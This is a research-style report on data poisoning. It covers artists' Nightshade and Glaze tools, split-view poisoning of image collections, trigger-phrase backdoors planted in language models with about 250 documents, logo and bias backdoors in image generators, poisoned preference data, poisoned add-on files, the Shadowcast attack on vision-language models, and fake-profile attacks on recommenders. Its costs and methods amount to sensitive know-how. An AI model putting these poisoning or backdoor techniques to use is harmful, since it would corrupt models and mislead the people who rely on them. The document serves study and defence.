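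Cropping or JPEG compression weakened the protection substantially. The researchers then made a stronger version that accounts for such changes. With this version, edits succeeded only 3 percent as often as with unprotected pictures. That figure rose to 55 percent when the researchers first compressed and resized the protected pictures to imitate what social media sites do to uploads. Posting a picture on such a site could therefore remove about half of its protection before any forger sees it.

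## Have artists poisoned any image generator in public use?

Nobody appears to have documented a case of artists damaging an image generator that the public uses. No company is known to have reported one, and nobody seems to have published a count of Nightshade pictures in a public training set. The OECD's AI incident database entry *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023) classes the practice as a hazard because the news story it drew on reported no actual harm. In MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, the security researcher Vitaly Shmatikov said that poisoning of modern models hadn't yet been seen in practice but could be "just a matter of time". Both statements predate Nightshade's release in January 2024, but nothing published since clearly contradicts them.

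AI companies have said very little about poisoning. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked how they might respond to Nightshade. According to the games-industry site 80 Level, OpenAI told another outlet that it was always trying to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", but wouldn't discuss poisoning directly. A company might call something abuse and prepare for it whether or not it has ever succeeded, so 80 Level was wrong to take the word as a sign that the tools work.

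Strange pictures are also weak evidence of poisoning, because generators make mistakes without it. In the Nightshade experiments, clean models failed the classifier's test up to 8 percent of the time. Tom's Guide suggests that getting an egg when you ask for a red balloon means someone has poisoned the generator's dataset, but it may be an ordinary mistake. Better evidence would be a model that repeatedly drew the same wrong thing for one word, especially if someone also found altered pictures in its training data.

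### Why the lack of a known case proves little

Outsiders can rarely check for altered pictures in a generator's training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how far current generators still rely on the LAION collections. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing Glaze's perturbations, notes that altered pictures also carry no label. Researchers could run a detector such as LightShed over a recent public collection and count the altered pictures, but no such count seems to exist.

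A company that found damage could return to an earlier copy of the model and would have little reason to tell anyone. It might never notice damage that affected only one rare word. The lack of public reports is better evidence against a dramatic failure, because users would have complained if a popular generator had started producing noise in response to ordinary prompts.

### Downloads and poisoned pictures

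Many people have downloaded the tools. The University of Chicago group released Glaze in March 2023 and counted a million downloads by July. Before Nightshade came out, Ben Zhao of the Glaze team put the count at more than 1.6 million in TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*. Nightshade then had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, VentureBeat reported. Zhao later said that Glaze had reached five million in 21 months, or by about December 2024, and University of Chicago Magazine's undated *Poisoning the machine* adds that the count had since risen to almost seven million. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge gave a figure of almost nine million for both tools together. The Glaze Project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered Glaze 2.2 in November 2026 but gave no newer count.

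Most of these downloads seem to be of Glaze, which isn't meant to corrupt a general model. Each download also doesn't necessarily represent a new user, since an artist may download several versions and some people never use what they download. The developers can't count the altered pictures because Glaze runs offline and, as the Glaze Project explains, sends no art back to them. The exception is WebGlaze, an invitation-only version that runs on servers the group pays for.

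Altering pictures also takes time. Shan and colleagues reported that Nightshade takes a minute and a half per picture on a good graphics card, so a portfolio of 100 pictures would take two and a half hours. *GLEAN* estimated that producing a Glazed dataset from large WikiArt pictures would take four to seven months on one card.

An altered picture then has to reach a training set. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Shan confirmed that Nightshade can only affect models whose developers scrape the picture after the artist has posted it. LAION-5B came out in 2022, before either tool existed, so its original pictures contain none of this poison. The number of poisoned pictures in a later training set would be roughly

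$$N = U \times k \times s \times f$$

where $U$ is the number of artists who use Nightshade, $k$ is the number of altered pictures each one posts, $s$ is the share that the developer scrapes, and $f$ is the share of those that survives filtering. Nobody has measured any of these. Suppose 100,000 artists each post 20 pictures, the developer scrapes half, and a filter as strict as LAION-5B's keeps a tenth of them. That leaves 100,000 poisoned pictures.

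If the artists attack 1,000 different words, each word gets 100 poisoned pictures, far below the 4,800 that the 2 percent ratio suggests for a word with 240,000 clean pictures. If they all agree on 20 words, each gets 5,000, which might be enough. But if the developer uses a detector as good as LightShed was in its tests, only about 20 of the 100,000 poisoned pictures will remain. Nine million downloads could therefore have seriously damaged a few words or had no effect at all.

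### Changing the pictures behind a list

Someone who wants to poison an existing collection can change the pictures it points to. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues call this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Because collections such as LAION-5B only list web addresses, a developer who downloads the pictures a year later may get different ones from the ones the compilers saw. An artist could replace old drawings on her website with Nightshade versions at the same addresses. An outsider can buy an expired domain name and put poisoned pictures at the addresses listed in the collection.

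Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten image collections and checked the prices of those for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the pictures in any of the collections. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 pictures. To check whether people still downloaded these old collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They poisoned none of them, because their server returned a "not found" error for every request.

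The attacker can't change the captions in the list but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack and, for example, put a picture of a cat at an address whose caption mentions a dog.

The researchers simulated this by swapping 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of the collection, and training a CLIP model on it. They tried to make the model mislabel one chosen picture, and this worked 60 percent of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 pictures, they tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

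These success rates don't apply to image generators. The attack only had to change how CLIP classified one picture. An artist who wants a generator to draw cats whenever someone asks for a dog has to outweigh what it learns from all the real dog pictures. A poisoned CLIP model could still harm generators indirectly, because developers use CLIP to filter training pictures.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain, but a speculator had bought it and was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but about 183 million of its pictures had changed at least slightly by August 2022, and they examined only a few thousand of the domains involved. The search also ended more than a year before Nightshade came out,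 so it could not have detected artists' use of that tool.

After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, published a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Developers have to switch the check on, and it discards many pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Most of the others had presumably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing.

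A hash check would also reject the Nightshade versions that an artist had put in place of her old drawings. She could still poison a future collection, because if she alters a picture before the compilers find it, they will record the hash of the altered file. Three large collections published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### The study with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger training collections need about the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones, whereas the 2 percent ratio implies that they need more. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text.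 They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough for models of every size tested, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

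It doesn't follow that 250 pictures could corrupt any image generator. A trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so nothing else in the training data contradicts what the model learns about it. "Dog" appears with many pictures of real dogs, and each of them weakens the false link created by the poisoned pictures. A fixed number of poisoned pictures could more plausibly be enough for a word nearly as rare as a trigger, such as the name of an invented character or a little-known artist.

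*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tested poisoning on models that learn from both pictures and text. An attack meant to mislead a CLIP model about one picture stopped improving after 35 poisoned examples. Attacks that planted hidden triggers needed 75 or 250 examples, depending on the type of trigger, to succeed more than 80 percent of the time on a measure that counts several of the model's top matches. The attacks needed more examples on a collection with noisier captions. A small number of poisoned image-text pairs can therefore be enough, but these attacks also targeted single pictures or triggers, and none of the models was a generator.

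Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Nightshade's false links lasted through further training on 200,000 clean pictures, but a large developer may use hundreds of millions in the later stages of training.

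### Poisoning as a deterrent

Nightshade could be useful to artists even if it never damages a public generator. Its developers say they want "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" rather than break models, according to MediaNama (2024). A company that cares only about money will keep scraping as long as

$$c + d + pR < \ell$$

where $c$ is the cost of collecting the pictures, $d$ is the cost of looking for poison, $p$ is the chance that enough poison gets through to ruin a training run, $R$ is the cost of a ruined run, and $\ell$ is the price of licensed pictures. Nightshade raises $d$ and $p$. The company doesn't have to suffer an attack to be deterred, as long as it believes that one is likely enough.

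A good detector makes this deterrent much weaker. If it ran as fast as the captioning model used for *GPIC*, and chip time cost a few dollars per hour, checking a billion pictures would cost less than $100,000. Licensing a billion pictures would cost $10 million even at one cent each. A company that discards the altered pictures can keep scraping the rest for free. Shan told The Markup that he would also count it as a success if companies discarded altered pictures, but artists still wouldn't be paid.

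There is little evidence that the tools have changed what companies do. Getty Images trained a generator on its own library, but announced it in September 2023, before Nightshade's release. Companies also have a legal reason to buy licences, since scraping has led to copyright suits against Stability AI and LAION. OpenAI began blocking some requests for pictures in the style of living artists after a public debate about copyright, the University of Cambridge reports, not after any known poisoning.

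Opt-outs have other likely causes, because artists were complaining about scraping before they had tools to resist it. The journalist Trevor Mogg reported that an early version of OpenAI's opt-out process required a separate application for every picture, with a copy and a description. The company Spawning lets artists search for their work in training data and ask developers to exclude it. But developers can ignore these requests, and Zhao said in a University of Chicago podcast that smaller companies could scrape without anyone knowing.

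No developer appears to have said that it excludes pictures altered with Glaze or Nightshade. The watermark filter in *Mage-Flow* was one of several filters for picture quality, so it probably had little to do with the wishes of the pictures' owners.

Threats of poisoning have at least become part of artists' protests. When Adobe's customers feared it would train AI on their files, one threatened to fill 20 gigabytes of online storage with poisoned pictures, according to The Stack's *Adobe privacy crisis deepens as users threaten “Nightshade” attacks*. Adobe tried to reassure its customers, but others were cancelling their accounts, so it's impossible to say whether the threat made any difference.

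Website owners can also make scraping harder without altering their pictures. Spawning's program Kudurru detects attempts to collect large numbers of pictures from a site, and the owner can then block the scraper or send it the wrong pictures. TRT World reported that more than 1,000 websites had joined. Sending the wrong pictures, like other label poisoning, would do little harm to a developer that writes its own captions.

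Large rights holders may have a better chance of poisoning a generator than individual artists. A film studio could publish thousands of pictures of one character, all altered to make a model associate that character with the same wrong concept, and wouldn't need to persuade strangers to cooperate. Zhao said that several companies had asked about using Nightshade, but no studio is known to have tried this.

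## Can poisoned training data put propaganda or advertising into generated images?

Unlike an artist who uses Nightshade to make a generator fail, an advertiser or propagandist needs it to keep working, because people who get bad pictures will switch to another model and never see the message. The poisoned generator has to draw what the prompt asks for while promoting something through details the prompt leaves open, such as the brand of a backpack or the look of a politician. Researchers have managed this in experiments by poisoning captioned pictures, the human judgements developers use to improve a model, or the add-on files users download. Their papers report no real campaign that used any of these methods.

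### Biased pictures with true captions

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) tried to make an image generator draw a bald president in a red tie whenever a prompt mentioned both a president and writing. They made 400 such pictures with Midjourney, a commercial generator, and left the baldness and the tie out of the captions. They added ordinary pictures whose captions contained only one of the two words, so that the model would learn to respond only to the pair. Then they fine-tuned SDXL on the whole set.

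On 300 varied prompts that contained both words, the poisoned model drew the bald president in a red tie 65 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an unpoisoned model. With only one of the words, the rates were 10 and 4 percent. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. Other biases were harder to confine to prompts with both trigger words. A model that had learned to draw female professors when a prompt contained both "professor" and "cinematic" also drew them 49 percent of the time when the prompt contained only one, up from 15 percent.

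A user who sees one of these pictures has no reason to suspect bias, since a president could be bald. Someone would have to generate many pictures with the right pair of words in the prompt to find it. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the method could promote a politician or party, but their bald president is a harmless example, and they leave the effect on people's beliefs to future work.

The attack costs $13 to $18 for 400 pictures, and the attacker might only have to post them where a company's scraper will find them. The bias stayed well above normal even when the 400 pictures made up 0.2 percent of a set of 200,000. Concept sparsity probably helps the attacker, because few captions mention both a president and writing. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pairs weakened the bias but didn't remove it. *AutoDebias* (2025) proposes a more targeted repair that uses CLIP to guide the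 training that erases the link.

Captioning models may be a bigger obstacle to the attack, which relies on captions that leave out the bald head and the tie. A model that describes pictures in detail would probably mention both, and the generator would then learn to draw them mainly when someone asks for them.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, showed that an attacker doesn't need trigger words. A generator tends to reproduce anything that appears repeatedly in its training pictures, even if no caption mentions it. When they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, the model put the toy into every test picture, including a campfire scene.

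The researchers then wrote a program that finds a natural place for a logo in a picture, such as the front of a backpack, and paints it there in the picture's style. They used it to add eight invented logos, in separate runs, to 3,000 pictures from a public collection, and fine-tuned SDXL on the results. In some runs they added the logo only to pictures of backpacks, which made "backpack" a trigger word. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the logo.

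| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger word | Trigger word "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 8.5 |
| 5% | not tested | 48.5 |
| 10% | not tested | 61.0 |
| 25% | 10.5 | 78.5 |
| 50% | 25.6 | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0 | not tested |

Without a trigger word, the attack requires poisoning a larger share of the training data than anyone could by posting pictures for scrapers to find. Jang and colleagues instead consider an attacker who publishes a whole dataset on a site such as Hugging Face and so controls every picture in it. The victims would be people who fine-tune a model on that dataset and anyone who later uses the model.

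The logo is plainly visible in the finished pictures but looks like part of the scene. Human reviewers rarely flagged the poisoned training pictures as manipulated, and GPT-4o flagged them about as often as it flagged clean ones. GPT-4o did better when shown several pictures at once, because it could then detect the repeated logo.

Because the logo is an ordinary part of the picture, the attack, unlike Nightshade's perturbations, doesn't depend on a particular image encoder. It also worked on FLUX, which drew the logo 24 percent of the time when every training picture contained it. A model that Jang and colleagues trained on the poisoned model's output drew the logo too, so people who share their generated pictures could spread the logo without knowing.

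### Poisoned preferences

Many developers now train their generators further on people's preferences. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined 14 generators in *The Alignment Illusion*. All five released since August 2025 with a public technical report had received this training, while developers had not reported it for any of the older ones.

Annotators see two pictures made for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices by minimising

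$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

where $r(p,x)$ is the score it gives picture $x$ for prompt $p$, $x_w$ is the picture the annotator chose and $x_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen picture's score rises above the other's. The generator then learns to make pictures that get high scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the choices.

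Training an image generator on clean preference data can weaken the effect of earlier poisoning. Duan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when a prompt mentioned a joker, and the effect faded during this further training. They then poisoned the preference data, in an attack called BadReward.

The more realistic form of BadReward works with honest annotators. To make a generator draw bald chief executives, the attacker submits a good picture of an executive with hair, paired with a worse picture. The attacker perturbs the good picture so that the features the reward model uses are those of a bald man. Annotators choose this picture because it is better, and the reward model learns to give bald executives higher scores. In a test by Duan and colleagues, a few annotators chose the altered picture in 92 percent of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1 percent of the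 altered pictures as odd.

The researchers added poisoned pairs to a public collection of 44,900 comparisons, so that these pairs made up 2 percent of the data. The table shows how often, in percent, the generators added the unrequested detail for four of the six goals the researchers tried.

| Word in the prompt and added detail | SDXL: clean | SDXL: trained directly | SDXL: reward model | SD 3.5: clean | SD 3.5: trained directly | SD 3.5: reward model |
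|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CEO", bald | 5 | 54 | 63 | 9 | 92 | 65 |
| "fruit", strawberry | 9 | 79 | 86 | 6 | 97 | 90 |
| "old", eyeglasses | 27 | 97 | 84 | 8 | 92 | 88 |
| "cat", anime style | 4 | 83 | 53 | 0 | 16 | 2 |

The attack failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw anime cats, probably because the clean model never drew one unprompted in 256 attempts. Training with a reward model can only strengthen what the generator already does occasionally. This could limit advertising more than stereotypes, since a generator will hardly ever draw a new company's logo by chance. None of the attack's six goals involved a brand or a politician.

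Each picture looks normal by itself, but a user who keeps asking for fruit and getting strawberries may become suspicious. The poisoned pairs are also hard to filter out. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical tests. When they set each test to discard 1 percent of the clean pairs, none caught more than 7 percent of the poisoned ones.

The attack's weak point is the access it requires. The attacker has to get pictures into the comparisons and needs a copy of the image encoder that the reward model uses (or the generator's own encoder, if there is no reward model). Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume access to the annotation process and can't verify it. Outsiders can't add pictures if a company's annotators compare only images from its own models, so a developer who collects preference data from public sources is a more likely victim.

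### Add-on files and edited pictures

An attacker who can't reach anyone else's training data can poison a model and give it away. Chen and colleagues did this with add-on files for image generators. They took popular files that each add an art style and trained copies that kept the style but drew a Nike logo whenever the prompt mentioned sportswear.

With five such files, the logo appeared in 91 to 96 percent of the pictures, compared with about 4 percent for clean files. Without the word "sportswear", the logo appeared at most 6 percentage points more often with the poisoned files than with clean ones. Older methods did badly on files this small. When Chen and colleagues adapted Nightshade and the method of Naseh and colleagues to these files, the logo appeared only about 6 percent of the time.

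Users often merge several add-on files and share the result, which could spread the poison. In a test with a file that put phishing links into pictures, the links still appeared 97 percent of the time when the file was merged with a clean one at equal weight, and 73 percent of the time when the clean file had 1.5 times the weight.

Chen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned files to two sharing sites, Civitai and Liblib. The files passed both sites' checks, which cover preview pictures and duplicates of existing files but not the model's weights. The researchers kept the files private and deleted them after the tests, so the public never used them. In a separate pilot, benign-looking variants of popular files were downloaded more than 100 times within a day.

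A real campaign of this kind could be hard to prove. Unpoisoned models sometimes generate images with a Nike logo too, and an attacker could say that the extra logos were an accident.

Whole models can spread in the same way. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes an attacker who enters a poisoned generator in a public ranking, where people vote between pictures from two unnamed models. The attacker can recognize the poisoned model's picture by its hidden logo and vote for it.

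Pictures can also carry advertising into an image editor that nobody has poisoned. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (2026), Sun, Hon and colleagues hid logos in plain backgrounds by changing colour values by only 2 out of 255. A user might have a picture of a dog with a faint Mercedes-Benz logo behind it and ask an editor to show the dog driving a car. The editor picks up the logo and draws a Mercedes.

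The researchers tested six logos, with 100 editing tasks for each. The logo became visible in 52 percent of pictures edited with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37 percent of those edited with GPT Image 1.5, compared with 3 percent when there was no hidden logo. These rates are higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose tasks that suited each logo. In an earlier test, the Mercedes logo appeared 45 percent of the time when the user asked for a car but only 4 percent of the time when the user asked for a bag.

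The attacker in this experiment runs a free image service that adds the logo to every picture, so the attack involves no training data. In a second version, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX to produce the hidden logos itself, as an attacker might do before offering the model for download. In about 32 percent of the pictures where the model placed a logo, the logo was invisible at first and visible after editing. Redrawing the plain parts of the background before editing stopped 87 percent of the attacks from the image service and 92 percent of those from the poisoned model.

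Someone who runs an image service has simpler ways to spread propaganda than poisoning training data. *FameBias* (Roh, Yuan and Mao, 2024) made chosen public figures appear in pictures by changing the vectors that represent the user's prompt. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used a similar change to give pictures a chosen emotional tone. Neither method requires retraining the generator. Poisoning is more useful to outsiders, who have to influence a model that someone else runs.

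### Models that describe pictures

A propagandist could also poison a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, using 3,500 clean pictures with descriptions and a small number of poisoned ones. Each poisoned example was a photograph of Biden, perturbed to have the features of a picture of Trump, with a true description that named Biden. The model learned to connect those features with Biden's name.

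Thirty poisoned examples, less than 1 percent of the data, made the model call Trump "Joe Biden" in more than 60 percent of new, unaltered photographs. With more than 50 poisoned examples, the rate was over 95 percent. The model did about as well as before on two standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would see no sign of the attack.

This label attack produces a mistake that most users would spot. The researchers also tried a persuasion attack, which they expected to be more insidious. They started with photographs of healthy meals and text explaining why the food was nutritious, then altered the photographs so their features resembled those of junk food. The poisoned model then described real junk food as healthy and gave reasons. Human raters found its answers coherent, though slightly less relevant to the picture than a clean model's.

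In another test, they trained the model to describe children playing video games as getting healthy exercise. The clean model already did so for about half of the pictures, so some of the apparent success was not due to the poison.

The attacker needs to get examples into the fine-tuning data, and their true descriptions help them pass a human check. The attack is stronger if the attacker has a copy of the model's image encoder, but examples made with other models usually worked too. JPEG compression stopped the attack in only one of the four tasks, and Xu and colleagues didn't test any defences designed for poisoning. If a developer used a poisoned model to caption training pictures, a generator could learn the false names from unaltered photographs.

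## How do fake users change what a recommender learns?

An attacker can poison a recommender by having a group of fake accounts rate, click on or watch chosen items, a method called fake-profile injection or shilling.

### Early fake profiles

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested the method on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their own research group. The data contained about a million one-to-five-star ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people. They picked 22 films to promote, ranging from popular ones to one that nobody had rated, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each fake user gave the 22 films five stars and also rated every other film.

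The ratings of the other films matter because of how the recommender makes its predictions. One of the two systems that Lam and Riedl attacked relies on the ratings of similar people:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $p_{u,i}$ is the rating that the system predicts person $u$ will give film $i$, and $\bar r_u$ is the average of that person's ratings. The sums run over the 20 people $v$ who have rated the film and whose tastes are most like $u$'s, and $w_{u,v}$ measures how alike $u$ and $v$ are. A fake user can affect the prediction only by being one of those 20. The more successful fake users therefore rated each film close to its average, which film sites often publish, and so resembled many real people at once.

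Suppose only eight real people have rated an obscure film. The system can't find 20 real neighbours, so fake users fill the remaining places if their ratings are similar enough to those of $u$. If a fake user's average rating is 3.6, its five-star rating counts as 1.4 above average and raises the prediction. For a film with thousands of ratings, many more real people compete with the fake users for the 20 places. Lam and Riedl found that the attack had the most effect on films with few ratings.

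Before the attack, an average of 0.57 of the 22 films appeared in a person's top 40 recommendations. With 100 fake users, just over 1 percent of all users, that average rose to about 11.5. The system's average prediction error increased by about 0.02 stars, so an operator who monitored only accuracy could easily have missed the attack. The fake users would still have been easy to catch because they rated every film, which hardly any real person does.

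The other system compared films instead of people and was harder to manipulate. The best attack raised the average number of promoted films in the top 40 from 0.24 to about 0.8. Crude fake users could even backfire. When 100 of them gave the 22 films one star and rated everything else at random, this system recommended the films more than three times as often.

### Choosing the best fake ratings

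Later researchers wrote programs to choose the fake ratings. The programs usually try to raise the target item's hit rate, which is the share of genuine users who find it among their top recommendations, often the top ten. With $R$ for the genuine ratings and $\tilde R$ for the fake ones, the attacker's two nested problems become

$$\max_{\tilde R}\; \text{HR}_t(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, R \cup \tilde R)$$

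$\text{HR}_t$ is the hit rate of target $t$, and $\theta^*$ is the model trained on all the ratings. The attacker has a fixed number of fake users. Each can rate the target and at most $n$ other items, because an account that rates thousands of items would look suspicious. The ratings must be whole numbers on the site's scale.

In a common type of recommender, matrix factorisation, training gives each user a vector $x_u$ and each item a vector $y_i$, and the predicted rating is their product $x_u^\top y_i$. Training looks for the vectors that solve

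$$\min_{X,Y} \sum_{(u,i)} \left(r_{ui} - x_u^\top y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first sum runs over all recorded ratings, and the term with $\lambda$ keeps the vectors from growing too large. Fake users have their own vectors, but they share the item vectors with everyone else. When a fake user gives the target item five stars, training shifts that item's vector, which changes the prediction for every genuine user.

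Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, derive the size of this shift. It is easiest to follow if every vector is a single number. For a fake user with the number $z$, a small increase in the rating $r$ it gives the target changes the target's number $y_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial r} = \frac{z}{\lambda + \sum_u x_u^2 + z^2}$$

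The sum runs over the genuine users who have rated the target. If their numbers and $z$ all equal 1 and $\lambda$ is negligible, the rate is 1/11 for an item with ten genuine ratings and 1/1,001 for an item with a thousand. Each fake rating therefore has about 90 times as much influence on the less popular item.

Finding the best fake ratings exactly is very hard. One dataset that Fang and colleagues used, from the review site Yelp, has 25,229 items. A fake user who rates 20 of them can choose those 20 in more than $10^{69}$ ways, even before deciding on the ratings. The hit rate also changes in jumps, because a slightly higher prediction makes no difference until the target enters a user's top ten recommendations. A program that tries small changes therefore gets little guidance, and it would have to retrain the recommender to see the effect of each change.

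Attackers can only approximate the most effective fake ratings. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues let the fake ratings take fractional values while searching for effective ones. After each training run, their program estimates how a small change to each fake rating would change the trained model, adjusts the fake ratings and trains again. They assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings, and defended this assumption as a test of the worst case.

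Their strongest attack randomly chose which films each fake user would rate, and a statistical test could distinguish these choices from those of real people. They then added a term that rewards fake users for behaving like real ones. This made the attack slightly weaker, but the test no longer detected a difference.

Fang and colleagues create one fake user at a time. They replace the hit rate with a smooth score that improves as the target's predicted rating approaches those of the items in users' top tens. They calculate this score only for the 400 genuine users whose ratings most influence predictions for the target, and use it to choose 20 other items for the fake user to rate. They then draw these ratings at random around each item's average so that they look normal.

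*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a recommender built on a neural network. The attackers train a copy of the recommender with the extra goal of recommending the target item to as many people as possible. They then have each new fake user rate the items that the altered copy predicts that user would like. Each time they use an item, they lower its chance of being chosen again so that the fake users don't all rate the same things.

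### What the attacks achieved

The table shows how the last two attacks performed on randomly chosen target items. The Yelp and Amazon results are from Fang and colleagues, and the rest are from Huang and colleagues. The last column is the increase in hit rate multiplied by the number of genuine users.

| Data | Genuine users | Fake users | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | Extra people reached |
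|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11,534 | 58 (0.5%) | 0.15% | 22.6% | 2,600 |
| Amazon music | 8,844 | 44 (0.5%) | 0.17% | 15.2% | 1,330 |
| MovieLens, large set | 6,040 | 302 (5%) | 0.17% | 0.99% | 50 |
| MovieLens, small set | 943 | 47 (5%) | 0.25% | 1.5% | 12 |
| Last.fm music | 701 | 35 (5%) | 0.24% | 2.4% | 15 |

Fang and colleagues reached about 45 people per fake user on Yelp, whereas Huang and colleagues needed several fake users to reach one person on MovieLens. Huang and colleagues suggest that recommenders are easier to attack when they have less data, but this can't explain all of the difference, because the Last.fm set has about 23 records per item, hardly more than Yelp's 20.

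Both papers also tested one of the attacks by Li and colleagues with 5 percent fake users. It reached a hit rate of 64 percent against matrix factorisation on Yelp, but only 2.1 percent against the neural network on Last.fm. The choice of data and model made far more difference than the choice of attack, so neither paper helps much in predicting the hit rate on a real platform.

The more advanced attack, by Fang and colleagues, had the greatest advantage over an older one when there were few fake users. With 0.3 percent fake users on Yelp, its hit rate was 6.4 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the older attack. With 5 percent, the hit rates were 68 and 64 percent. Someone who controls thousands of accounts may therefore gain little from the more advanced method.

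Huang and colleagues could also promote an item without having the fake users rate it. On the small MovieLens set, this raised the hit rate from 0.25 to 0.64 percent, while simpler attacks had almost no effect. The fake users only have to rate other items that the recommender will link to the target. An investigator who checks only the accounts that rated a suspicious item would therefore miss the fake users.

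### An example with co-views

Many shopping and video sites have a list headed "People who viewed this also viewed". To make it, a site can count how often people view two items in the same session and divide by a number that depends on how popular the items are:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{\text{co-views of } A \text{ and } B}{\sqrt{\text{views of } A \times \text{views of } B}}$$

Suppose item A has 1,000 views. A rival item, B, has 400 views and 60 co-views with A. An attacker wants to promote item T, which has 25 views and 5 co-views with A. A script opens A and then T in 80 fake sessions, which adds 80 views to each item and 80 co-views between them.

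| Item compared with A | Before | After 80 fake sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rival B | $60/\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 400} = 0.095$ | $60/\sqrt{1{,}080 \times 400} = 0.091$ |
| Target T | $5/\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 25} = 0.03$ | $85/\sqrt{1{,}080 \times 105} = 0.25$ |

T's score is now almost three times B's. B's score has dropped slightly, although B got no fake views, because A has more views and the 60 co-views count for less. The site hasn't trained a model here, but its table of co-views is wrong.

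If B has the last place on A's list, the attacker needs far fewer than 80 sessions to replace it. The views of A affect both scores equally, so T overtakes B after $m$ fake sessions if

$$\frac{5+m}{\sqrt{25+m}} > \frac{60}{\sqrt{400}} = 3$$

This is true from the 14th session on.

Getting onto a popular item's list takes many more sessions, because the items already there tend to have many real co-views with it. If A and B had 100 times as many views and co-views, the right-hand side would be 30 instead of 3, and the attacker would need 915 sessions. A popular target is also harder to promote. If T had 2,500 views and still only 5 co-views with the original A, it would take 150 sessions to overtake B, because T's many other views lower its score. A new clip with hardly any views therefore takes far fewer sessions to promote than an established one.

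Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, write that Amazon has published a method equivalent to this formula and that YouTube described one without the square root. Without the square root, T would score higher than B even before the attack (0.0002 compared with 0.00015). YouTube excluded videos with fewer than a minimum number of views to avoid recommending very obscure ones. Fake sessions can also help a video reach this minimum.

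An attacker with a limited number of sessions also has to decide which lists to target. Yang, Gong and Cai treat this as a budgeting problem:

$$\max \sum_j a_j w_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j m_j \le M$$

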